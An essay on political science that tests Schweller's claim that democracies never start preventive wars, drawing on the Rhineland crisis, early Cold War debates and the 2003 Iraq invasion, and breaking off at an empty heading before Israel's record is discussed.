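# Do Democracies Wage Preventive War? Israel's Record as a Test

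## What counts as a preventive war

A preventive war is one that a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger. Historians find this reasoning behind wars across nearly three thousand years, but whether democracies act on it is a much newer question. In *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, the American political scientist Randall Schweller (1992) argued that authoritarian leaders in decline have preferred to meet a rising challenger with preventive war, and that no democracy has ever started one.

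Israel is a difficult case for this claim because it is a democracy that attacked Egypt in 1956, an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, a Syrian one in 2007, and Iran in 2025 and again, alongside the United States, in 2026. If any of these was a preventive war in Schweller's sense, his claim that no democracy ever wages one is false. The question also matters for a newer kind of power shift, in which a democracy sees a rival state trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Much of the disagreement about Israel is over what makes a war preventive, when an attack counts as a war, and which states are democracies.

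### Prevention and preemption

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy (2011) defines the term as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states. Its logic is "better now than later". A state sees a rival gaining on it, expects that in some years it will have to fight from a weaker position or give in to larger demands, and chooses to fight while its odds are better. The particular dispute, such as one over a border or a waterway, is secondary.

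Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a common example of preventive war. Copeland (2011), in *A Tragic Choice*, argues that Japanese leaders expected economic and military decline because the restrictive trade policies of the Depression years threatened to cut Japan off from resources it badly needed. They saw war in 1941 as a desperate choice but thought waiting would be worse.

A preventive strike has the same motive as a preventive war but is a limited attack, usually on one facility or programme. In 1994 American officials debated such a strike on North Korea's nuclear facilities but did not go ahead. Levy expects these strikes mostly when a rival is about to cross a military threshold, the clearest being the nuclear one. The attacker has to judge whether the strike will work, how the target will respond, and how soon it could rebuild. If the target can rebuild within a few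 years, the gain may not be worth the risk.

Preemption means striking first because the enemy seems about to attack. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study of American strategy, says a preemptor wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 is an example of preemption. As American troops advanced towards the Yalu River, Chinese leaders feared they would attack China next. Betts (2003), in an essay also called *Striking First*, thinks the Americans almost certainly would not have. China's attack was still preemptive, because the term depends on what leaders believed when they decided to attack.

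Preemption and prevention require different evidence. A preemptor needs to know whether the enemy is about to attack, and troop movements give some indication. A preventive attacker has to forecast how strong the enemy will be years from now and how it will use that strength. Betts therefore accepts preemption in principle but thinks preventive war is almost always a bad choice, since conflicts often cool with time and enemies sometimes become allies.

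International law accepts genuine preemption as self-defence and usually rejects prevention. This gives governments a reason to call every first strike preemptive, so a government's own label is poor evidence of its motive. The Bush administration called its 2003 invasion of Iraq preemptive, for example, but both RAND and Betts class it as preventive.

Some cases are hard to classify as preventive or preemptive. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American leaders had a preventive motive because the threat was long-term, but they might have been able to remove it only by striking at once, as in preemption. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, contends more broadly that academics struggle to draw the line clearly and that much of the distinction reflects moral preference. That seems right about borderline cases but too sweeping about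 the rest. One can usually ask whether leaders feared the forces the enemy already had in the field or the ones it would have later.

### Why a promise from the rising state does not help

War hurts both sides, so two states that know roughly how a war would end could agree to something like that result without fighting. It is therefore not obvious why a power shift should lead to war. The standard explanation is the commitment problem, which James Fearon and Robert Powell modeled formally. Levy reports that theorists count it among only two or three ways that rational states end up at war.

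Suppose one state is stronger today and its neighbour will be stronger in ten years. Any bargain they make now reflects the current balance of power, and both governments know that the neighbour will be able to demand better terms later. The neighbour can promise not to, and may mean it, but no authority above states can enforce the promise, and the leaders who made it may be gone by then. The neighbour also cannot hand over its future strength in advance. The declining state has to weigh war today against worsening bargains later. If the expected shift in power is large enough, nothing the neighbour can offer now will make up for those later bargains.

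According to Levy, a declining state is more tempted to wage preventive war when the power shift will be large, permanent and fast, and when it expects its rival to exploit the advantage, for instance because the two have an unresolved territorial dispute. It is less tempted when it can find allies or build up its own arms. Many power shifts have not led to preventive war. Britain did not fight the United States when it fell behind at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States let first the Soviet Union and then China acquire nuclear weapons. So the commitment problem explains why a state might want a preventive war, but a theory of which states start one needs another factor, and Schweller adds the type of government.

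### A motive rather than a kind of war

Levy prefers to treat prevention as a strategy, or as one of several motives that push a government towards war, rather than to treat preventive wars as a category. He objects that the category builds a cause into the name of the thing to be explained without specifying how strong that cause must be. If the preventive motive must be sufficient to produce the war on its own, Levy can think of no war that qualifies. If it need only be necessary, other causes may have been necessary too, and the label hides them; his example is Israel's campaign of 1956. He keeps the phrase for convenience and uses it for a war whose primary cause is the preventive motive.

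"Primary" is a matter of judgement, and scholars have classified the First World War differently. Levy uses Germany's fear of a rising Russia as an example of preventive thinking. Dan Reiter, as Betts reports, counted the war as one of only three preemptive wars in a century, along with China's intervention in Korea and Israel's attack of June 1967. RAND finds both motives at work, because German leaders wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong, and several powers wanted to move before their enemies did once the crisis of July 1914 began.

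Scholars disagree even about whether Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 was preventive. RAND excludes it from its study as opportunistic aggression, arguing that Japan wanted to cripple American power in the Pacific before the United States could use it to obstruct a Japanese conquest of Southeast Asia. Like Copeland, RAND recognizes the economic pressure on Japan, and it traces the conquest to Japan's need for oil under an American embargo. But RAND counts a war as preventive only if the attacker is trying to head off an attack by the other side, whereas for Levy it is enough that the attacker is trying to head off its own decline.

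Counts of preventive wars depend on how the term is defined. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, examined the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 and classed 19 to 33 percent of them as preemptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 percent. His data did not record how imminent a threat was, so he could not separate the two. He used existing codings of which states wanted to change the status quo, and counted a war as preemptive or preventive when a state content with the status quo attacked one that wanted to change it.

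This rule can miss a state that fears decline and also wants more territory. It may also include cases unlike Levy's. Lindley's attackers had on average less than half the power of the states they attacked, whereas Levy says that weaker states rarely choose preventive war against stronger ones and treats Japan in 1941 as an exception. Lindley's percentages are a reasonable sign that anticipatory wars are not freak events, but they are of little use for deciding whether a particular democracy fought a preventive one.

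Other scholars broaden the definition. Jonathan Renshon counts any action that a state takes to forestall a grave threat to national security, including a threatened loss of status or prestige. The historian Paul Schroeder accepts Levy's "better now than later" but adds wars that states fight to rescue a collapsing international order, where reducing the opponent's power is not the main aim. Levy objects that both definitions group together too many different things, which makes it harder to identify causes.

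The choice of definition affects whether a case counts against Schweller. Under Renshon's definition, a democracy that fought to protect its prestige could be a counterexample, although Schweller's argument concerns a declining state and a rising challenger. Levy's narrower definition matches that argument, so a case that meets it is stronger evidence against him.

### When an attack is a war, and a state a democracy

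Schweller uses the definition of war from the Correlates of War Project, which catalogues wars since 1816. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* defines war as sustained combat between organised armed forces with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths, and the project later specified that these must occur within twelve months. Only military deaths count. In a war between states, the threshold applies to the combined deaths of all participants, and a state qualifies as a participant if it loses 100 people or has 1,000 armed personnel in active combat.

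The rule keeps border skirmishes out of the statistics and gives researchers a common list of wars. But it also means that a raid that destroys a reactor and kills a dozen people is not a war, whatever its motive. In principle, neither is a bombing campaign that kills thousands of civilians and few soldiers. A democracy could therefore carry out any number of such preventive strikes without contradicting Schweller's claim as he worded it.

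Whether a strike meets the threshold also depends on how the target responds. Levy points out that a limited strike can escalate to all-out war if the target fights back. Two governments could therefore make the same decision for the same reason, but only the one whose target fought back would appear in the data.

A one-night raid would normally fail even the lower threshold used by the Center for Systemic Peace, whose rival list of armed conflicts requires 500 directly related deaths at a rate of about 100 a year. How much a strike counts as evidence therefore depends on the reasons behind Schweller's claim. A strike is a problem for the theory if democracies hold back because their citizens think it wrong to attack first, but a limited strike is consistent with the theory if they hold back because voters will not bear the burden of a large war. Version 4.0 of the Correlates of War Project's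 *COW War Data* stops in 2007 and its companion file on pairs of states stops in 2010, so neither covers the most recent attacks.

Researchers decide which states are democracies in much the same way, by listing criteria and checking each country against them. Schweller drew on Michael Doyle, whose test for a liberal state includes voting rights for at least 30 percent of men, and for women within a generation of when they first demand them, as well as a market economy with private property. R. J. Rummel also includes economic freedom in his measure, and Erich Weede objects that definitions of democracy usually leave it out. Schweller reports that adding legal rights and economic freedom did not change how he coded any of his cases.

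The criteria for democracy can matter a great deal. Imperial Germany gave adult men the vote for its parliament, but the emperor appointed the chancellor. A coder who looked only at male suffrage would count one of the standard examples of preventive war as a war waged by a democracy.

### Three claims about democracy and war

People often confuse Schweller's claim with two others. The better known is the democratic peace, the finding that democracies do not fight each other. Zeev Maoz and Nasrin Abdolali, whom Schweller cites, found that democracies rarely clash and never go to war with one another. Melvin Small and David Singer found the same pattern but attributed it to how few democracies have shared a border since 1816.

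A broader claim is that democracies fight less, whoever the opponent. Levy's *Domestic Politics and War* (1988) treats this as a separate question, and the evidence for it is weaker. Small and Singer did not attribute the peace between democracies to any inherent peacefulness. Maoz and Abdolali even found that conflict in the international system rose with the share of possible country pairs in which both were democracies.

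Schweller's claim that democracies do not fight preventive wars is separate from the claims that democracies are generally peaceful and that they do not fight one another (the democratic peace). A democracy could go to war every decade, over colonies or to defend allies, without contradicting him. If it attacked a rising dictatorship to stop its rise, it would contradict him but not the democratic peace. Egypt, Iraq, Syria and Iran were not democracies when Israel attacked them, so Israel's record cannot be evidence against the democratic peace. Geis and Wagner (2008), in *From Democratic Peace to Democratic Distinctiveness*, describe how this research has widened from peace between democracies to the effects of democratic politics on a range of security issues. Schweller's thesis belongs to this wider research.

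The thesis comes in stronger and weaker forms. In the abstract of his article, he says that no democracy has ever started a preventive war, and one clear case would refute that. In a note he narrows the reasoning, saying that public opinion and institutions in a democracy work against preventive war on strong opponents but not on weak ones. An attack on a much weaker state would therefore not count against the narrower version. Levy thinks even the version about states of comparable strength is too strong, and finds it plausible only that democracies are more constrained than other states. Testing that would require comparing how often democracies and other governments attack when they face similar shifts in power, and one country's history can supply only part of the evidence.

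## Why democracies are said to avoid preventive war

Schweller argues in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that democracies have never started a preventive war, because their voters and institutions make such a war too damaging for their leaders.

### The claim and its limits

Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, quotes Schweller as finding that non-democracies started every preventive war a great power has launched, from Sparta's war on a rising Athens to Nazi Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union. Schweller considers only wars between states, and excludes imperial conquest because the power relationship between an empire and its subjects differs from that between two rival states. This removes many cases, since 51 of the 118 international wars between 1816 and 1980 in the list he used were "extrasystemic", meaning that a state fought an opponent outside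 the system of recognised states.

Schweller limited his theory to great powers and left out colonial wars. The second limit follows from his reasoning, since voters who dread the losses of war have less reason to object to a small colonial expedition. The restriction to great powers is harder to justify this way, since the citizens of a small democracy lose just as much in a war against an equal. Schweller discussed Israel separately, as a case that needed its own explanation.

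An autocracy that lets a rival rise is consistent with Schweller's claim, because he does not say that non-democracies always attack. In 1866, for example, France under Napoleon III stayed out of the war between Prussia and Austria over who would lead Germany, although the winner was bound to become a stronger neighbour.

### What a declining state does instead

Schweller's model predicts how a declining state will respond to a challenger based on whether each is a democracy. Walker's (2008) dissertation *Strategies of Prevention*, which tests the model, sets out the predictions as follows.

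| | Challenger is a democracy | Challenger is not a democracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declining state is a democracy | Accommodation | Defensive alliance |
| Declining state is not a democracy | Preventive war or defensive alliance | Preventive war or defensive alliance |

Britain, for example, accommodated the rise of the United States by withdrawing the Royal Navy from the Western Hemisphere and leaving the Americans in charge of security there. The United States formed a defensive alliance, NATO, against the Soviet Union.

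A declining state can also build up its own forces, which Schweller calls internal balancing. Democracies find this difficult because voters dislike paying for it. Schweller cites Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, whom Winston Churchill criticized for not proposing more rearmament in 1935. Baldwin replied that nothing would have made him more certain to lose the election than telling the country to rearm because Germany was doing so.

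Walker also reports that Schweller leaves open that a democracy might start a preventive war against a non-democratic challenger if it expected a short war with few losses. The strongest version of Schweller's thesis is therefore that a democracy will not start a preventive war against a rival able to inflict heavy losses on it.

Walker tested the model on American policy towards Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain from the 1860s to the 1990s, using a Correlates of War index of national power to determine when each country was gaining on the United States. The model did poorly before 1933. In the 1860s it predicted alliances against Russia and Japan, both autocracies, but the United States was friendly with Russia and tended to favour Japan. In the 1930s it correctly predicted a growing alignment against Germany and Japan, but no similar alignment formed against the Soviet Union. Walker calls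 the model completely accurate for the years after 1945.

Part of that later success was easy to predict. Walker's index shows Britain gaining on the United States as late as the 1980s, and the model correctly predicts that the Americans would accommodate it, but Walker himself says war between the two was never a real possibility. The prediction of an alliance against the Soviet Union is more impressive.

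Walker's other cases raise a problem for the historical part of Schweller's argument. He studied periods of decline in Britain, Russia and the United States across most of two centuries and found no full-scale preventive war by any of them. Russia was an autocracy for nearly all of that time, and it often did nothing about a rising rival. If preventive wars between great powers are this rare under any type of government, the absence of democratic ones is weaker evidence that democracy prevents them. The thesis then depends more on whether its proposed mechanisms are real.

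### Voters and the cost of war

Schweller drew on Immanuel Kant's idea that citizens will be slow to agree to a war that they must fight and pay for. Their support should be especially hard to win for a preventive war, because the enemy has not attacked and the government can justify the deaths, taxes and conscription only by forecasting what the enemy would otherwise do years later. Robert Tucker, a scholar of American ideas about war whom Silverstone cites, thought Americans resist the premise that a war is inevitable. If the government attacks anyway and wins, it cannot show voters the worse war it prevented, so it may get little credit.

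Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström, in *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, build this penalty into a formal model. The leader of a full democracy who attacks a country that is not hostile loses the support of the median voter, the voter in the middle of the range of opinion. But leaders in the model also risk losing power if they fail to stand up to a foreign threat. Voters can therefore push a leader towards war if they see the rising state as hostile, or away from it if they do not. As a result, more democratic countries in the model are not always more peaceful.

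Silverstone points out a more basic difficulty. Voters dislike the burdens of any war, so that dislike cannot explain why democracies would avoid preventive wars in particular while fighting plenty of others. Schweller's explanation works only if voters object to something about preventive war itself.

### The moral objection

Schweller argues that a democracy's policies must in the end conform to its citizens' moral values, and that citizens raised to value individual liberty recoil from killing large numbers of people merely because they assume their own future safety requires it. Before him, the historian Alfred Vagts had called preventive war taboo for democracies. Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of power politics, had thought Americans could accept war only as a natural catastrophe or another nation's evil deed, never as something their own government had planned.

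A norm against striking first would explain why preventive war is harder for democracies than other wars. It is less clear whether the norm is strong enough to stop a frightened public, partly because some moral arguments favour striking first. In the late 1940s the American political theorist James Burnham argued that striking the Soviet Union first was a duty if it would save lives overall. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner against nuclear weapons, also favoured American preventive action while the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb.

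The norm has also changed over time. Schweller himself notes that the classic doctrine of the just war included preventive war. But the Nuremberg tribunal allowed preventive action on foreign territory only where the need for self-defence was instant and overwhelming. The norm could loosen again, and Levy observes that American attitudes to preventive war have varied.

### Planning in the open

Vagts also made an institutional argument, that aristocrats had proposed preventive wars and weighed them in secret councils but had rarely argued for them in public. George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, thought a preventive war needed secrecy, flexibility and speed, and that the American system allowed none of these because too many people in separate branches of government had to take part.

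Kennan's argument is strongest for a surprise attack that needs the legislature's approval. It is weaker where a small cabinet can decide on war, as in many parliamentary systems, and it does not apply to a government willing to argue for its war openly. A legislature may still refuse, but the obstacle would then be public opinion rather than a lack of secrecy.

Schweller adds that an army needs an offensive doctrine to start a preventive war. A democracy that has trained and equipped its army only to defend the frontier may therefore have no suitable force to send when a rival begins to rise.

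### Leaving the problem to a successor

Elections may also make leaders think less about the long term. Levy explains that a leader who starts a war must bear the political damage, while the harm from letting a rival grow may fall on whoever holds office ten years later. There is strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after losing a war, so they have more to fear from a risky one. Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear strategy, thought it very unlike politicians to risk everything now for a speculative long-term gain.

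Brodie was writing about politicians in general. Bismarck, who did not depend on voters to stay in power, said he could not see Providence's cards well enough to fight a war merely because it might come later. Levy also doubts that short time horizons alone determine whether leaders choose preventive war. Psychologists have found that people take bigger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and that they discount future losses less than future gains. A leader who sees decline as a loss may therefore find preventive war more attractive than Brodie supposed.

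### A worked example

A numerical example shows how these mechanisms could prevent a war. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 today and 1 again tomorrow. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.7, but a war tomorrow with probability only 0.3. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize from then on.

If the declining state fights today, it has a 0.7 chance of winning a prize worth 2 in total. Its expected payoff after the cost of the war is 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3.

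If the declining state keeps the peace, the most its rival can give up today is all of today's prize, worth 1. Tomorrow the rival will be stronger and will only have to offer what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2, less than attacking today, so the declining state attacks.

The war is wasteful and leaves the rival with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the rival could commit to handing over 0.4 tomorrow, the declining state would get 1.4 and the rival 0.6, and both would be better off than if they fought. The commitment problem is that nothing can hold the rival to that promise once it is strong.

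Now suppose the leader of the declining state has a short horizon, giving today a weight of 1 and tomorrow a smaller weight, *w*. Fighting is then worth 0.7(1 + *w*) − 0.1, and peace is worth 1 + 0.2*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.8, so a leader who gives tomorrow a weight of 0.8 or less has no reason to fight.

Suppose instead that the leader values tomorrow as much as today but faces a political penalty for starting the war. Fighting is worth 1.3 minus the penalty, so peace is better if the penalty is above 0.1.

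| Leader's situation | Value of war | Value of peace | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full weight on tomorrow, no penalty | 1.30 | 1.20 | War |
| Weight of 0.8 on tomorrow | 1.16 | 1.16 | No reason to fight |
| Weight of 0.5 on tomorrow | 0.95 | 1.10 | Peace |
| Penalty of 0.15 for starting the war | 1.15 | 1.20 | Peace |
| Same penalty, but tomorrow's chance of winning falls to 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.00 | War |

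The penalty has to apply to the preventive war in particular. Suppose voters dislike all wars, so that the declining state's cost of fighting rises from 0.1 to 0.2 both today and tomorrow. War today is then worth 1.2. But the state's threat to fight tomorrow is also weaker, so the rival has to offer only 0.1, and peace is worth 1.1. The gap is still 0.1, so the state still attacks. The leader would hold back only if the cost of war reached 0.4. The example supports Silverstone's objection, since a general dislike of war does much less to prevent this war than specific opposition to starting it.

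In the last row of the table, the expected power shift is larger and the same penalty no longer prevents the war. If democratic politics works this way, democracies should start fewer preventive wars than other states facing similar shifts, but still start some when the shift is large enough.

The example also suggests why a democracy might accommodate a rising democracy. If its leaders trust the rising state to concede 0.3 or more tomorrow, peace is worth at least as much as war, and they have no reason to attack.

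### The Rhineland, 1936

In March 1936 Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the part of Germany bordering France that the treaties after the First World War had demilitarised. France and Britain did not respond with force. Many historians think the two countries could have beaten Germany then with far smaller losses than they suffered in the Second World War, so the crisis is the standard example of democracies passing up a preventive war.

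Schweller uses Germany's remilitarization of the Rhineland in 1936 to show how voters and institutions restrained leaders. Anthony Eden, then Britain's foreign secretary, later wrote that few would dispute in theory that Hitler's first breach of an agreement deserved an answer, by force if necessary, but that "nobody was prepared to do it, in this country literally nobody". In France, scandals had discredited parliament, and the prime minister, Pierre Laval, had recently resigned after a public outcry over his plan to appease Italy at Ethiopia's expense.

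The testimony is useful but partly self-serving. Baldwin was defending himself against Churchill when he blamed the voters, and Eden wrote his memoirs long after everyone knew what Hitler went on to do. The case also fits the moral mechanism poorly, because Germany had broken a treaty and France and Britain could have presented an attack as enforcement of the law. They still refused, which suggests that the public feared another war of any kind more than it objected to preventive war in particular.

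Historians disagree about whether Britain and France had a real opportunity to stop Germany in 1936. Stephen Schuker, whose dissent Schweller acknowledges, argues that Germany was already far stronger than the two countries combined, and that the last chances to stop it had come in the first half of the 1930s. Williamson Murray thinks the Allies could have beaten Germany as late as 1938. If Schuker is right, the two democracies did not pass up a favourable war in 1936, and the better test case is their failure to act a few years earlier.

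Levy also reports a later study by Silverstone, who argues that British and French leaders held back because they feared a preventive war would lack legitimacy at home, even if they won it, and would leave an unstable and illegitimate order in Europe. The fear about legitimacy at home fits Schweller's argument because it concerns what citizens would support, but the fear about the European order could also have restrained a cautious autocrat. Levy considers Silverstone's argument important but thinks it needs more evidence.

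Levy's own explanation of British appeasement, developed with Norrin Ripsman, does not depend on Britain being a democracy. They argue that British leaders expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, because Britain was rearming and would catch up, and used appeasement to buy time. A state that expects to be stronger later has the opposite of a preventive motive, whatever its form of government. Still, voters may have played a part. Baldwin's remark implies that Britain needed the time partly because its government had been afraid to ask them for rearmament sooner.

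The Rhineland crisis only partly supports Schweller's argument. Elected leaders believed that the public would not support a war, but the crisis does not show that they would have attacked if the public had been willing.

### The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945–1954

After 1945 the United States had nuclear weapons and expected the Soviet Union to acquire them. Some American officials wanted to prevent this by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would destroy any unfriendly state's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. During the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948, the defence secretary and the Air Force chief of staff recommended that President Truman consider a plan to hit the Soviet Union with about 100 nuclear bombs.

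The United States could not have carried out that plan. Silverstone notes that it had 13 atomic weapons in July 1947, and about 50 bombs and 32 bombers able to deliver them at the time of the blockade. American leaders also feared that the Soviets would counterattack in Western Europe with conventional forces, so we cannot conclude that moral objections stopped a preventive war before 1949. Truman did not order a crash programme to build the necessary force, but he believed that the United States would stay decisively ahead for years. Because he did not expect a damaging power shift, he had no preventive motive to resist.

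This changed when the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949 and North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. The government's reaction that year is the best evidence for Schweller's view.

In April 1950 Truman's advisers produced NSC-68, the strategy paper that set out containment in detail. It described the Soviet Union as bent on world domination and forecast that its arsenal would grow from 10 to 20 bombs in 1950 to 200 by mid-1954. This was a strong case for preventive war, but NSC-68 rejected it because a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and the responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". When the head of the Air War College, General Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to, Truman dismissed him. Truman then told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not of free countries.

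NSC-68 predicted that most Americans would rally behind the war effort at first, but warned that they might have doubts later. Political scientists call this rise in support after military action begins a rally effect. If leaders expect a rally effect, the penalty in the worked example may be small when they make their decision, even if many voters disapprove of preventive war beforehand.

Polls from these years show that most Americans opposed preventive war, even though most expected a major war with the Soviet Union. In August 1954, 13 percent agreed that the United States should attack while it still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs, and 76 percent disagreed. That October, 64 percent expected such a war sooner or later.

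The pollsters did not ask Americans why they opposed a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Some may have objected to killing millions of Soviet civilians, while others may have feared Soviet retaliation or still hoped for diplomacy, which had strong support. Silverstone concludes that the early Cold War is not a fair test of whether democracies can start preventive wars, since any such war would have meant an unprovoked nuclear attack on cities. Americans rejected an extremely destructive preventive war, but their opposition is not evidence of how they would have judged a smaller one.

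Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, is harder for Schweller to explain. Silverstone draws on the research of the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that Eisenhower took preventive war seriously in private. After the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an endless arms race would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he thought, the country might owe it to future generations to start the war at the best moment it could choose. In June 1954 he asked the National Security Council whether the United States should get ready to fight the Soviet Union, and added that he had raised the question before and had never meant it as a joke.

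Walker says that the expected toll of war ruled out most high-level discussion of preventive war against the Soviet Union. This is hard to accept, because the records that Silverstone cites show that the discussion reached the president more than once. The expected toll seems to have decided the outcome without preventing the discussion.

By the end of 1954 Eisenhower had rejected preventive war and signed a policy paper that ruled it out. Silverstone finds three reasons, none of them a belief that such a war was wrong in itself. Eisenhower expected a Soviet nuclear reply that would kill millions of Americans, and he did not know what anyone could do with the world after winning such a war. He also thought it practically impossible for Congress to meet, debate and vote on a surprise attack in secret, an argument close to Kennan's. A dictator could have shared the first two worries. Only the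 third came from the American form of government, and it would not have restrained a president willing to order the attack on his own.

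## The case that democracies do wage preventive war

Eisenhower rejected preventive war mainly because the Soviet Union could have killed millions of Americans in retaliation, which a weak rival could not do. Critics of Schweller's claim therefore look for cases in which a democracy could attack with losses it was willing to accept. The most important such case outside Israel's history is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

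*Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (Levy 2008), Levy's presidential address to the International Studies Association, makes the general argument against the claim that democracies never wage preventive war. He had already studied Israel's 1956 campaign, with Joseph Gochal, as a case of a democracy acting on the preventive motive. His argument allows that democracies may still be more constrained than other states. That weaker claim could be true however many preventive wars democracies fought, as long as other governments in the same position attacked more often.

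Levy also quotes Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that the American public supports really bold action only out of "great anger or great fright", and that a sudden rise in an enemy's strength would not be frightening enough. If he was right, the restraint should weaken whenever some other shock, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, causes such anger or fright.

### The invasion of Iraq

The Bush administration called the invasion preemptive, but it described a future threat. In January 2002 Bush spoke of a "grave and growing danger" from Iraq's efforts to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In June he told cadets at West Point that a country that waits for threats to materialise fully will have waited too long. In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, the administration conceded that lawyers had usually looked for a visible mobilisation of enemy forces before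 accepting a first strike, and proposed to relax that standard. In October Bush admitted that the United States did not know how close Iraq was to a nuclear weapon, and said it had every reason to assume the worst.

American intelligence did not expect an early attack either. That October the director of the CIA, George Tenet, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iraq seemed for the time being to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. The agency thought Iraq was most likely to use its weapons of mass destruction if the Americans attacked first. Silverstone, who reviewed this record weeks before the invasion, adds that Americans had debated the war for nearly 18 months before their forces were ready to fight it, which is longer than they would have debated if an attack had been imminent.

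American officials feared that an Iraqi bomb would make it far more dangerous to intervene in the Gulf, because Iraq could strike American troops or allies in reply. They also feared that Saddam Hussein might try to extend his influence there. Iraq was never going to overtake the United States, but Levy allows for this kind of case, since a rising state may threaten the attacker's allies more than the attacker itself.

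In October 2002 the House of Representatives authorised the use of force against Iraq by 296 votes to 133, and the Senate by 77 to 23. The British House of Commons also voted for the war, in March 2003. According to Silverstone, no democracy had before debated and approved a preventive war so openly. The votes are hard to reconcile with Kennan's view that such a war needed secrecy and that the American system could not provide it. The Bush administration did not need secrecy because the United States was much stronger than Iraq and the administration was willing to argue its case in public.

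Silverstone read the whole congressional debate and counted the reasons members gave. The sample is nearly complete, since 95 percent of senators and 84 percent of the representatives who voted also spoke. The table shows what share of the representatives who spoke, and of all senators, gave each main reason.

| Reason given | House | Senate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For: Iraq's links to terrorists | 38% | 44% |
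| For: the attacks of 11 September | 33% | 42% |
| For: Iraq's weapons of mass destruction | 33% | 52% |
| For: the failure to stop Germany before 1939 | 9% | 8% |
| Against: preventive war is wrong | 23% | 13% |
| Against: practical costs | 11% | 20% |
| Against: no imminent threat or link to 11 September | 9% | 11% |
| Against: the United States should not act alone | 7% | 15% |

Members of Congress did raise the moral objection that Schweller describes. Of the representatives who opposed the war, 70 percent rejected preventive war on principle, which was their most common argument. Jim Leach, a Republican from Iowa, appealed to the old American standard that the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming, leaving no moment for deliberation. Senator Edward Kennedy said that earlier generations of Americans had rejected preventive war on both moral and practical grounds, and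 that his own should do the same.

Only 22 senators spoke against preventive war as a strategy, and nine of them, including Joe Biden, Hillary Clinton and John Kerry, still voted for the 2002 Iraq resolution. Dick Armey, the Republican majority leader in the House, said in August that an unprovoked attack would not be consistent with what the nation should be, but he voted yes in October. Senator Richard Durbin proposed authorising force only against an imminent threat, which would have made the resolution preemptive rather than preventive. Thirty senators supported his proposal, and after it failed, eight of them voted for the original text.

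Party and ideology explained the votes far better than any shared democratic value did. In the House, 98 percent of conservatives voted for the war and 71 percent of liberals voted against it. In the Senate, every conservative voted for it, and liberals split 21 to 19 in favour. Members' speeches are an imperfect guide to their motives, because they were explaining themselves to voters a month before congressional elections. Their concern with voters also makes the speeches relevant, because Schweller's mechanism works through politicians' fear of voters. Most of these politicians evidently judged it safer to support a preventive war than to oppose one.

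### What the public would accept

Voters' answers depended on how general the question was. In the summer of 2002 the Pew Research Center asked Americans to choose between deterring hostile states that sought weapons of mass destruction and attacking them first. Sixty-six percent chose deterrence and 25 percent chose attacking first, with similar results across parties, ages and sexes. Yet support for using force to remove Saddam Hussein never fell below half in the polls from November 2001 to January 2003 that Silverstone collected.

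After the invasion he ran his own national survey, which he reports in *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2005). In November 2003, 76 percent of respondents agreed that the United States should not attack states that pose no imminent threat, and 18 percent disagreed. He then made the threat more specific.

| Question | For using force | Against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A state that poses no imminent threat | 18% | 76% |
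| A state developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | 50% | 43% |
| Iran, if suspected of developing nuclear weapons | 47% | 43% |

The weapons in these questions did not have to threaten the United States directly. Silverstone concludes that Americans have no general norm against preventive war, which seems right if a norm is a rule people follow even when they have a reason to break it. But the public was split, and attacking Iran did not have majority support. The survey came eight months into a war that had already divided Americans by party. Party and ideology were again the best predictors of the answers, so some respondents may have been giving their opinion of President Bush.

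Polls from before the Iraq war suggest that the public wanted evidence. In January 2003, 76 percent favoured force if United Nations inspectors found that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Support fell to 46 percent if the inspectors found only that Iraq could easily make them, and to 29 percent if they found no weapons but Iraq could not prove it had none. The inspectors had found no stockpiles when the invasion began in March, yet about seven in ten Americans supported the war in its first days. The January polls were a poor guide to what people would accept once their government had decided. This is the rally effect that NSC-68 had anticipated half a century earlier.

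Support also dropped when pollsters mentioned casualties or the absence of allies. In the same month, 68 percent backed military action, but 43 percent did if thousands of American soldiers would be killed or wounded, and 26 percent did if the allies refused to join. Silverstone is right that these drops are weak evidence of reluctance about preventive war in particular. Before the 1991 Gulf War, which followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and was not mainly about prevention, support hovered around 37 percent until the United Nations Security Council approved the use of force.

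### Other motives for the war

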